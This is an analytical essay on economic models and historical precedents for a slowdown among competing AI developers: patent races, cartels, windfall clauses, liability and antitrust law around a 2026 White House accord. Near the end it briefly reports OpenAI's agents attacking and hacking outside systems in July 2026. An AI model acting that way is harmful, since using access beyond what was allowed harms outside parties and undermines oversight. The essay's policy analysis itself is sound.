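Experiments on patent races leave out the danger, but they test how leaders and followers behave. Zizzo (2002) had people play Harris and Vickers's model of a patent race, in which the leader should make more effort than the follower. Leaders didn't invest more than followers who were close behind, and the race didn't become a monopoly as the gap widened.

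In *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the rules should determine whether competition lasts. Players in the experiment reacted to such changes much less than the theory predicts, and in most versions one of them gained a lasting lead.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran 470 races with 94 people. The rules were nearly the same as in the earlier step race, with players moving zero, one or two steps a round, but if both players moved, each gained an extra step by learning from the other. Players started level, or two or four steps apart.

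| Position | Steps per round in theory | Steps per round chosen, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 to 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 | 1.47 to 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 | 0.84 to 0.96 |

The order matches the theory, but followers gave up and leaders relaxed much less than it predicts. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time, so most of the followers' extra effort was wasted. An AI company with a clear lead may likewise face rivals who keep trying when they have little chance of winning. That would leave it less room to slow down alone than the theory suggests.

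An earlier experiment by Silipo (2005), which Kassab and Xie summarize, comes closest to a slowdown agreement because players could choose between cooperating on research and competing. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. Level rivals would also break an agreement in the step race, but that race began two steps from the end. These results suggest that the leading companies are more likely to keep an agreement now than when they think the finish is close.

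### How long cartels last

Members of a cartel agree to hold back, but no court will enforce the agreement, and they can gain by cheating. When firms agree to raise prices, each sells less than it would like to at the agreed price. Many economists followed Stigler in expecting such agreements to collapse quickly.

Many cartels collapse quickly, but others last for years. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) found an average life of about five years across a range of studies. A large group of cartels lasted less than a year, another group five to ten years, and a few survived for decades. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had successfully prosecuted since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven, and fewer than one in ten ended within two years.

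Nearly 80% of the 81 cartels ended when antitrust authorities stepped in. Only six ended mainly because members cheated, and those six had lasted 7.7 years on average. Cheating was common in many of the others, but those cartels survived it.

Competition from outsiders could be more damaging. Chinese producers' share of the world vitamin B6 market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and by the first half of 1994 the members of the vitamin B6 cartel had decided to end it. Levenstein and Suslow concluded in their 2006 survey that entry by new producers and failures of bargaining break up more cartels than cheating does. A slowdown among a few AI companies would face the same threat from developers outside it, who may be only months behind.

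Cartels worked hard to monitor their members. Many had members exchange sales figures or send them to a trade association or an independent auditor. Cartels that relied on trade associations were less likely to collapse on their own, and most cartels with many members had such an association. This is encouraging for the use of outside evaluators in AI companies, although sales are easier to measure than research progress.

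The evidence on punishment is less favorable to the models. Green and Porter (1984) theorized that occasional price wars keep a cartel alive, but Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels that retaliated against cheating were more likely to break up. About a third of the 81 cartels had arranged in advance to compensate members whose sales differed from their agreed share, and these were less likely to break up.

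Retaliation may be a symptom of a failing cartel rather than the cause. Even so, the cartels that lasted seem to have dealt with bad luck by adjusting the agreement instead of treating every shortfall as a breach. A slowdown agreement could also be adjusted when a company makes a lucky discovery while keeping to its research limits.

Patience also matters, as the repeated game predicts. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) covers more than 500 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and reports more breakups when real interest rates were high. Market interest rates made no clear difference to the 81 international cartels, but those with a member close to bankruptcy were more likely to collapse. An AI company that is running out of money might be an unreliable partner for the same reason.

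All these figures leave out cartels that nobody caught, which is a serious gap. Levenstein and Suslow think prosecutors often miss very short-lived cartels, which would make the 8.1-year average too high. Some long-lived cartels may also have escaped notice, which would make the average too low. Firms that tried to form a cartel and failed are missing too, so we can't use the data to estimate how often rivals manage to move from competition to restraint. And some cartels existed on paper for years with little effect on prices. A slowdown agreement could also exist on paper for years with little effect on the speed of AI development.

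A successful cartel raises its members' profits at once, while companies that slow down give up profits to avoid a disaster that might never have happened. A breach of a slowdown may also be harder to undo than a breach of a cartel agreement. The average cartel life of five to eight years is therefore evidence that rivals can restrain themselves, but it is a weaker guide to how long a slowdown would last.

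### Two restraints on technology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread drug resistance or cancer. Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause on most experiments with safety precautions that depended on the estimated risk.

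The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 lasted much longer. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships and other capital ships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. It also stopped most construction of such ships for ten years. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

| | Recombinant DNA pause | Washington Naval Treaty |
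|---|---|---|
| Prize | Favorable: mainly scientific credit, with little money yet in sight | Mixed: naval power mattered greatly, but no single ship would win it |
| Competitors | Favorable: many laboratories, but in a close community that relied on public funding | Mixed: only five countries, but with unequal limits |
| Risk | Favorable: an accident could harm the researchers themselves and the public | Weak: building ships was expensive and could lead to war, but wasn't dangerous in itself |
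| Visibility | Favorable: a scientist had to publish to get credit | Good for battleships, poor for the weight of smaller ships |

The DNA pause required little of its parties, since it covered only some experiments and lasted seven months. Anyone who broke it would have had to reveal the breach to get credit for the discovery. Commercial interest was only beginning, so a pause a few years later would have been a harder test. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and the biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976.

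The naval treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took about three years to build, and rivals would normally learn of one long before it could fight. In the terms of the repeated game, the detection lag was short compared with the time before a breach gave an advantage. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a navy could build, so the competition moved to cruisers until a treaty in 1930 restricted the three largest navies. Italy and Japan also built cruisers well over the weight limit, and a ship's weight was difficult to check from outside.

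Japan's departure fits the earlier point that a rule preserving the existing ranking is hardest on a party that hopes to rise. Its navy had wanted 70% of the American tonnage but got 60%, and in 1934 Japan demanded equality.

AI development offers a large prize, as the naval race did, and carries a shared danger like the one the biologists feared. Breaches of a slowdown agreement would be harder to detect than in either case, because a company can profit from using a new model internally without publishing anything or building anything its rivals would recognize as a breach.

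## Change what the winner gains

If a breach would be hard to detect, the parties can still try to make it less profitable. In the earlier two-developer example, a joint slowdown became stable once the risk of disaster reached 48%. Moving 40 of the winner's 100 to the loser lowered that threshold to 13%.

### Sharing the prize

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one form of sharing in *The Windfall Clause* (2019). A company that signs the clause promises to donate a large part of any profits so big that only an AI breakthrough that transforms the economy could produce them. The donations must benefit humanity broadly. The promise costs a company little when it signs, because it will probably never earn such profits.

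The windfall clause was mainly a way to spread AI's benefits. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether it would also make a race safer. They added it to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams give up safety to win. The model's enmity parameter, *E*, measures how much a team minds a rival's victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

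Suppose the winner donates a fraction *f* of a prize worth 1. Let *u* measure, on the same scale as enmity, how much firms mind the money going to the chosen causes. A safe victory is then worth 1 − *fu* to the winner, and (1 − *f*)*E* less than that to a loser. As a proportion of the winner's payoff, the gap is

*E*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *fu*)

This effective enmity replaces *E* in the formula for the risk of disaster. With two firms that know each other's capabilities, a maximum capability of 2, an enmity of 0.5 and *u* at 0.2, the results are:

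| Share of windfall pledged | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Average payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 22.9% | 0.58 |
| Half | 0.28 | 13.2% | 0.67 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

The firms gain by signing because the safer race is worth more to them than the money they give up. But if they like the causes no better than a rival's victory (*u* = 0.5), a half pledge lowers their average payoff to 0.53, so they won't sign, even though it would cut the risk to 16%. Bova and colleagues find that firms accept a full pledge if *u* is at most about 0.4. In a more dangerous race, they accept less attractive causes. At an enmity of 1, where the risk without a clause is 42%, the limit on *u* is about 0.7.

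In this model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed. Otherwise, signing could put a firm at a disadvantage, because investors could expect higher returns from firms that had not signed. The original proposal treats as valid the concern that the clause "will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms".

Firms might also want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. Bova and colleagues think this would rarely happen, but a leader that would be safe anyway gets nothing in return for its donation. With half the windfall pledged, the leader in the worked case would prefer to drop the clause in 60% of races. These withdrawals would add little risk, because in those races the leader would be at least 90% safe without a clause. If every such leader withdrew, the average risk would rise only from 13.2% to 13.4%.

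Tan treats a windfall clause as a payment to the loser. In the earlier example, a state would rather lead than follow above a threshold of 20. Giving the follower 40% of AGI's value raises that threshold to 100, and giving the follower 47.6% raises it to 420, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two states together. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last few percentage points before an equal split.

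Sharing makes a race safer by making defeat easier to accept, so it works only if the loser values what the winner gives up. If the winner instead gave half the value to causes that neither state cared about, the range in which states deploy at a loss would move from 20–220 to 40–440.

Even a generous agreement among companies to share the prize might leave much of the danger in place. If the three labs in Gan's model agreed to split half of the commercial prize equally, whoever won it, the chance of catastrophe would still be 49%.

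### Whether the winner would pay

A windfall clause makes a race safer only if the firms expect during the race that the winner will pay. If they think the winner has a one-in-four chance of honoring a half pledge, the risk in the worked case is 20.8% instead of 13.2%.

In a 2020 critique reproduced in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that a company that unexpectedly made $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on escaping the clause for that year alone. If drafting the clause had cost $10 million, it would have to withstand a legal effort a million times as expensive. Leike looked for precedents and found nothing close. In the McLibel case, McDonald's spent several million dollars against two activists who spent about £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one. A commenter replied that extra spending on lawyers brings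 diminishing returns, which is surely true, but a winner would need to find only one loophole.

*The Windfall Clause Has a Remedies Problem*, an essay by a law student, finds such loopholes in English law. Courts don't award damages for losses that were only "remote speculation", and a judge might treat a company's future windfall that way until shortly before it arrived. So a developer about to build the technology could break the contract and perhaps pay less than the 10% of its windfall it had promised, or nothing. It could also sell the technology to a buyer who had never signed, and a court wouldn't undo the sale if the buyer acted in good faith.

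The essay suggests having experts rather than judges assess the damages, or having the developer promise a special class of shares, since courts are more willing to enforce a promise of something unique. It says none of its remedies is foolproof.

Even if the winner pays, its donations could make the race worse. *A Windfall Clause for CEO Could Worsen AI Race Dynamics* argues that the winning company's management would probably choose the causes. Chief executives often have strong political views, and a fund of trillions would let the winner promote them. Suppose the winner in the worked case values donating half its windfall as much as keeping it, but the loser's enmity toward the donations is 0.8, compared with 0.5 toward the victory itself. Effective enmity then rises to 0.65, and the risk rises from 23% to 29%.

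The essay proposes that all the companies name the same beneficiaries in advance. One option is to name the investors in every company in the race, which would compensate the losers directly but, according to the essay, would probably violate antitrust law.

### Publishing every discovery

In Gan's extreme case, mentioned earlier, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, and all of them slow to the pace of a common rule without an agreement. One reason is that no lab can get ahead when all work from a shared frontier, so they stop competing for the prize.

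Sharing a frontier also changes how much of the danger a lab counts. With three separate frontiers, a lab gets all the time it saves by working faster but bears only a third of the danger. With a shared frontier, a lab's extra research saves a third as much time and adds a third as much danger. The two factors of one third cancel, so the lab weighs time against danger as it would under a common rule. The hurdle, or the amount of risk a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it, falls from 8.3% to 0.25%.

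That result requires complete and immediate publication. In Gan's full-speed scenario, labs cover the second half of the distance to the final model in about the last three months, so a lab that published three months late could keep all of that progress to itself.

Labs would also be tempted to withhold findings, because a lab that kept a discovery private would still have everyone else's. Like the slowdown itself, an agreement to publish would therefore be tempting to break, and an unpublished idea would probably be harder for inspectors to detect than a diverted data center.

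Foreign rivals could read the findings without publishing their own. Gan's model omits these rivals, but they could turn a race among a few domestic labs into one that no domestic agreement could slow.

The model also leaves out misuse, because its catastrophe comes from AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. If criminals or hostile states had a 1% chance each month of using the published methods to cause a disaster, the chance of such a disaster over the 69 months of Gan's slow takeoff would be 50%. Publishing safety findings would avoid much of this problem, but the contest would remain.

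### Joint research

Rivals could also decide together how much research to do. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out when two firms that do this choose less research than two that compete. Each firm's research *x* lowers its own unit cost by *x* and its rival's by β*x*. The spillover rate β is 0 if nothing leaks and 1 if the rival learns everything. After choosing their research, the firms compete for customers. Each firm's research is

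Competing: *m*(2 − β)/(*k* − (2 − β)(1 + β))

Cooperating: *m*(1 + β)/(*k* − (1 + β)²)

Here *m* is the difference between the highest price any customer would pay and the firms' initial unit cost, while *k* rises with the cost of research and with how steeply the price falls as output grows. If *m* is 10 and *k* is 9:

| Spillover rate | Research when competing | Research when cooperating | Change |
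|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 1.25 | −56% |
| 0.25 | 2.57 | 1.68 | −35% |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | None |
| 1 | 1.43 | 4.00 | +180% |

When little of a firm's research leaks to its rival, the research hurts the rival by taking away sales, so firms that maximize their joint profit do less of it than competing firms would. When more than half leaks, research helps the rival more than it hurts, and firms that maximize joint profit do more. Cooperation raises profits in both cases, so firms might agree to it even without fearing a disaster. But when little leaks, each could gain by secretly doing more research than agreed.

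Joint ventures usually share results, which raises the spillover rate. In a 1990 erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin give integrated laboratories as an example of a rate of 1. If two firms competing at a rate of 0.25 merged their laboratories, each would raise its research from 2.57 to 4 and use everything the other discovered. Their costs would fall two and a half times as much as before. A slowdown instead needs firms to agree on research budgets but keep their results to themselves.

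The table also qualifies the case for publication. Competing firms do half as much research when everything leaks as when nothing does, but each then benefits from both firms' work, so their costs fall by the same amount in either case. In Gan's model, labs slow down after publishing because they fear a shared disaster and because the model omits what they would earn from customers during the race.

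Pooling chips and data can also bring deployment closer. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) adds such deals to Tan's model. Suppose AGI is worth 18 to each party and pooling raises that by a fifth, to 21.6. Each party would then rather lead than follow, because the value is above the threshold of 20. Kapelko proposes that an intermediary arrange the deals, charge a fee equal to the harm expected from the speedup, and spend the money on safety research. The fee would grow with the harm a catastrophe would cause, but the labs' gain from the deal would not. If that harm were large enough, the labs would refuse the deal or arrange it privately, and no fee would be collected for safety research.

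### Making developers liable

In Tan's model a catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from deploying first, because it costs the leader and the follower the same. A penalty that falls only on the leader would. If the follower gets nothing and the leader must pay *P* whenever its AGI proves unsafe, leading is better than following only when AGI is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *q*)*P*)/*q*

where *I* is the cost of deployment and *q* the chance that AGI is safe. With the earlier figures, the threshold is 20 with no penalty, 220 with a penalty of 200 and 420 with a penalty of 400. The last of these is Tan's target. It is twice what a catastrophe costs each state, so it makes the leader act as if it bore the harm to both.

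No company or government could pay the damages from a global catastrophe, and human extinction would leave no one to receive them. Tan therefore wants developers to post money before they deploy, either in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, which holds capital in a separate fund until a defined event determines who gets it. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose the money even if no harm occurred.

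This design needs less money than Tan's formula would suggest. In the formula, the leader pays only if its AGI proves unsafe, which happens half the time in the example, but an uncertified developer would always lose its deposit. A deposit of 200 would therefore deter it as much as a liability of 400. A deposit that size still equals the full cost of a catastrophe to one state, but smaller deposits also help. A deposit of 50 would raise the threshold from 20 to 120.

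Tan expects liability to work best for severe disasters that people survive, since regulators could estimate their cost. A developer that expected to dominate its rivals might still consider the deposit worth paying. The scheme also needs a certifier that every party accepts and an authority that can seize the money. If only one state required a deposit of 50, its developer would wait to deploy until AGI was worth 120, while its rival would be willing to deploy at 20.

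### The price of computing power

Whoever controls the supply of computing power could change its price without the developers' consent. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studied whether a higher price would make a race safer. In its model, developers divide the computing power they buy between performance and safety. Performance grows in proportion to the computing power spent on it raised to the power β (which no longer stands for a spillover rate). Safety grows in proportion to the computing power spent on it raised to the power α, but better performance makes safety harder to achieve, and θ measures how much harder.

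If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by *c*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of *c*^(α − θβ). A higher price makes developers buy less of both, so it improves safety only when θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster, and a price rise makes it halve its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 83%. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 77%, because the loss of safety research matters more than the loss of performance. Researchers know much less about how safety scales with computing power than about how performance does, so a government couldn't be sure whether raising the price would make a disaster more or less likely.

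A discount on computing power for one developer can also either lower or raise the chance of disaster. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount brings that chance toward zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can spend its cheap computing power on safety. A small discount can instead encourage the favored developer to race harder. The result for large discounts assumes that a developer without serious rivals gains nothing from having better AI sooner, and few companies would agree that this is true of them.

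It is hard to choose which developer to help. If performance makes safety much harder to achieve, a discount for the more productive developer is better than one for its rival, because a wider lead relieves the pressure on the leader. But at the highest values of θ, giving no discount is better still. Helping the developer that takes safety more seriously is reliably better only if the winner alone can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is very easy to achieve.

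When developers differ instead in how much they would lose in a disaster, helping the less careful one is often safer. That developer can then put more into safety, and its careful rival won't sacrifice as much safety to keep up. These findings are patterns seen when solving the model numerically at many sets of values, not theorems.

### When better safety speeds up the race

Anyone can pay for safety research without waiting for the developers to agree. Gan finds that such research reduces the danger by less than one would expect, because labs respond by racing faster. The table shows the effect of getting more knowledge from each month of safety research than in the baseline. In the baseline, the risk is 75% and research takes 50% of computing power.

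| Yield of safety research | Risk if labs kept their old speed | Research share labs choose | Resulting risk | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times baseline | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times baseline | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice baseline | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

More productive safety research removes more of the remaining danger each month, but it also leaves less for another month to remove. In these cases the second effect is larger, so another month of delay is worth less to a lab. The hurdle stays at 8.3% because the prize still rewards speed, so with delay worth less, the labs accept less of it.

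A forecast of what safety research will achieve is too optimistic if it assumes that labs won't change their speed. But the change in speed cancels only a quarter to a third of the benefit, so it isn't a reason to spend less on safety. If the yield were a quarter below the baseline, the labs would race at 95% and the risk would be 89%.

Requiring every lab to do more safety research has a similar effect. If labs had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety research instead of 5%, they would put the other 75% into capability research, and the risk would be 54%. That would leave no computing power for customers, which no real company could sustain for long. Adding a common rule on speed to the 25% requirement would bring the risk to 4%.

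## Judge an agreement among companies

Anyone judging a slowdown among the leading American AI companies at the end of 2026 can follow the six steps in order, but only some of the inputs are well established.

| Step | Input | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The game | Whether each company would keep pacing if it were sure the others were | Disputed |
| The prize | What investors think the companies are worth | Known |
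| | How much of that depends on arriving first | Estimated, from one model |
| The competitors | Who is in the race | Known |
| | The gaps between internal models | Estimated |
| The risk | The hazard at full speed | Disputed |
| The information | Which companies have let outside evaluators in | Known |
| | How long a breach would go unnoticed | Estimated |
| The measures | What the companies may lawfully agree | Disputed |

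The prize is large. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But Gan's results depend heavily on how much a company would still be worth if it came second, which these valuations don't show.

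The five core developers in the race are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Gan's calculations assume three developers. METR's pilot covered all of the five except xAI, so evaluators start with less information about xAI than about the others.

The companies don't deny the risk. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The size of the risk is less certain. Gan's 75% matches an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, while the low case is 25%. At 25%, a common rule would still lower the chance of catastrophe, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The hurdle for accepting a month's delay would be about 7 times as high for a racing lab as under the common rule, instead of 33 times.

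These inputs don't settle the first step. In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that put the risk at 25% could keep an agreement to pace, but a company that put it at 10% would break it. A self-enforcing agreement among the five is therefore possible, but it depends on how high the least worried company puts the risk and how soon the others would notice a breach, and nobody has established either.

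### A pledge by one lab

Axios reported in the summer that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Gan calculates what would happen if one of three labs did and the other two chose their best replies. All three start at a research share of 50% and a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Research share the lab adopts | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if it slows alone | Chance if all three adopt that share | Part of the common rule's gain it achieves |
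|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the benefit comes from the lab's own restraint. At 0.06%, the level a common rule would set, its systems add almost no danger, and that alone would lower the risk to about 61%. The rivals' response accounts for the other four percentage points of the reduction.

Under Gan's formulas, a lab that kept the pledge, at 0.06%, would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from 33% to about 1%. Even after counting the lower risk, its expected payoff would drop by about a fifth, while each rival's would roughly double.

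A lab would give up much less with a milder pledge. At 5%, it would keep about a 15% chance of the prize, and its expected payoff would fall by only about 3%, while the chance of catastrophe would still fall by ten points. A lab that cared even a little about harm to outsiders would therefore have a reason to slow down alone, so the claim that no lab could accept the loss from doing so looks too strong. However, the model leaves out the investors, employees and customers who might leave a company that planned to finish a year late. With five labs, each would also account for a fifth of the danger instead of a third, so one lab's pledge would probably reduce the danger less.

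OpenAI paused its training after its agents' attack in July, according to Axios. But such a pause is easier to accept than a lasting pledge, because a company can deal with a security breach and resume before its rivals gain much.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the five developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain.) Each company promised four layers of controls:

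1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of its board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding". It sets no limit on how fast a company may develop AI and contains no penalties, though it leaves open that governments might later turn the steps into law. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

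Gan finds that the accord leaves the race unchanged, because each lab can still choose its own research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits could lower the risk by getting labs to do more safety research, but labs would also race faster, which would again cancel part of the benefit. If every lab doubled its safety share from 5% to 10% of computing power, the research share would rise from 50% to 59%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 67.5%. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change the incentive to race, because the law would still let each lab choose its own speed.

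Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work, and there is some reason to worry about the companies' internal checks. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can't do much if executives are free to ignore it, so the agreement depends heavily on the auditor and the board.

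The accord may matter more than Gan's result suggests. Labs in Gan's model can't react to one another, so information has no value to them, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model an embedded evaluator can determine whether firms pace themselves or race. The accord puts an auditor inside each company, which is the expensive part of an inspection system. But it doesn't require the companies to publish the results, and an auditor looking for dangerous capabilities doesn't have to record how quickly a company is advancing. If the auditors also measured speed and told the other signatories when a company was moving too fast, the accord would supply much of what a slowdown agreement needs.

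### A binding common rule

Congress could set a common rule by statute or authorize a federal agency to set one. The companies could also try to bind themselves by contract, which raises the antitrust problem discussed below. None of these steps looks imminent. Trump rejected calls for regulation in September, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

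An inspector enforcing a limit on research shares, like the one in Gan's model, would have to distinguish capability research from other work on the same chips. A lab's researchers and their AI agents also use the same models as its customers, so the inspector would need to know who was running a model and why.

Enforcing the strictest version would require extremely precise measurement. If inspectors could estimate a lab's research share only to within five percentage points, they couldn't tell a lab at the permitted 0.06% from one at 5%. Yet if all three labs were at 5% instead of 0.06%, the chance of catastrophe would be 40% instead of 6%. A looser limit would be easier to check but would remove less of the risk.

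Labs can also advance at different speeds while spending the same share of their computing power on research. Gan's model gives every lab the same amount of computing power, but real labs have different amounts. In the model, a lab with twice as much would advance about 40% faster at the same research share and level of capability. Regulators would have to choose between limiting the share, which favors the company with the most chips, and limiting the total computing power spent on research, which keeps that company from getting the full benefit of the chips it paid for.

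If two labs kept to 0.06% and the third secretly went to 5%, Gan's formulas imply that the third lab's expected payoff would rise by about 70%. To deter this, a fine would have to take most of the value of the lab's business. The calculation assumes that nobody notices until the race is over, so an enforcer that could find and stop the extra research within a few months would need much smaller fines.

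A rule could instead respond to dangerous capabilities. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, evaluators test frontier models, and a developer whose model fails pauses further work on it. Other developers are told of the failure and pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. This avoids having to account for every chip, but it lets companies race until a model fails. If the hazard rises quickly, a pause at that point could no longer be worth what they would give up.

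### Why a slowdown can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them.

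A joint pause takes the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a court could therefore find it illegal per se. The legal risk is small if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, because there is then no agreement, and greatest if the labs formally agree to pause. A pause is easier to defend if each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work.

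Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties make a pause stable by giving each lab confidence in the others. They also make it legally dangerous because, as Felstead points out, they would prove to a court that the labs had an agreement and what its terms were.

Saying that the pause is for safety may not protect the companies under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on people outside the market. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who needn't follow federal policy.

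On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company (by then called SpaceXAI) on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They say the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the other leaders endorsed it. They also say a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and they cite the July employee statement as a sign of earlier coordination.

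The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Fortune reports that they also don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They accept a pledge by a single lab, which in Gan's model achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, but leave the common rule to the government.

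### What US law allows

Companies have more freedom to cooperate on safety than to agree on speed. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives qualifying joint research the benefit of the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual harm, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. A 2015 law exempts the sharing of information about cybersecurity threats. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests building on both laws, and on several other tools:

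| Route | What it could cover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Joint safety standards | Tests, safeguards and audits | Doesn't directly limit speed |
| New agency guidelines, or a Justice Department review of a specific plan | Reassurance about how federal enforcers see it | Doesn't bind state attorneys general |
| Amending the joint research law | Temporary limits on output tied to a particular danger | Congress would have to act |
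| An antitrust exemption | Whatever its terms allow | Strong opposition |
| A legal duty to slow down | Speed itself | Congress would have to act |

The last route removes the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring.

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin providing assurance about safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Altman and Miller may well be right about evaluators and standards, but their points don't help much with a limit on speed, which carries the greatest legal risk. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would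 cover a coordinated slowdown.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries had long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition, because they would then have to consider many other social goals. A third preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives wouldn't keep it safe.

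An antitrust exemption alone would make a slowdown legal but not stable. In Gan's model, companies would break an agreement to slow down even if the agreement were legal. The exemption would help more if it let companies sign contracts that a court would enforce, which cartels cannot do. It would also help in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of hazards, where companies mainly need to assure one another that they will slow down.

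### The critics' case

The Trump administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies want an exemption so that they can keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking permission to limit development among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

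The models give some support to the suspicion that companies would use a slowdown agreement to raise their profits. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, when little of a firm's research leaks to its rival, the firms make more money by jointly cutting research, even though they face no danger. A slowdown could therefore be profitable for reasons unrelated to safety. In Gan's model, by contrast, the labs gain from a common rule only because it makes them more likely to survive. Without any danger, the delay would reduce their expected payoff by about 12%. But Gan's model leaves out prices and customers, the source of a cartel's profits, so it can't rule out a profit motive.

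The terms of an agreement would be better evidence. A slowdown meant for safety does not need to restrict prices or the supply of existing models, and Gan argues that regulators should distinguish such restrictions from limits on research. Labs could even use the computing power freed from research to serve more customers. Regulators could also look at whether the leading company insists on keeping its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's self-enforcing slowdown, the leader holds back while its rival catches up, but the leader would gain more from a rule that froze the gap.

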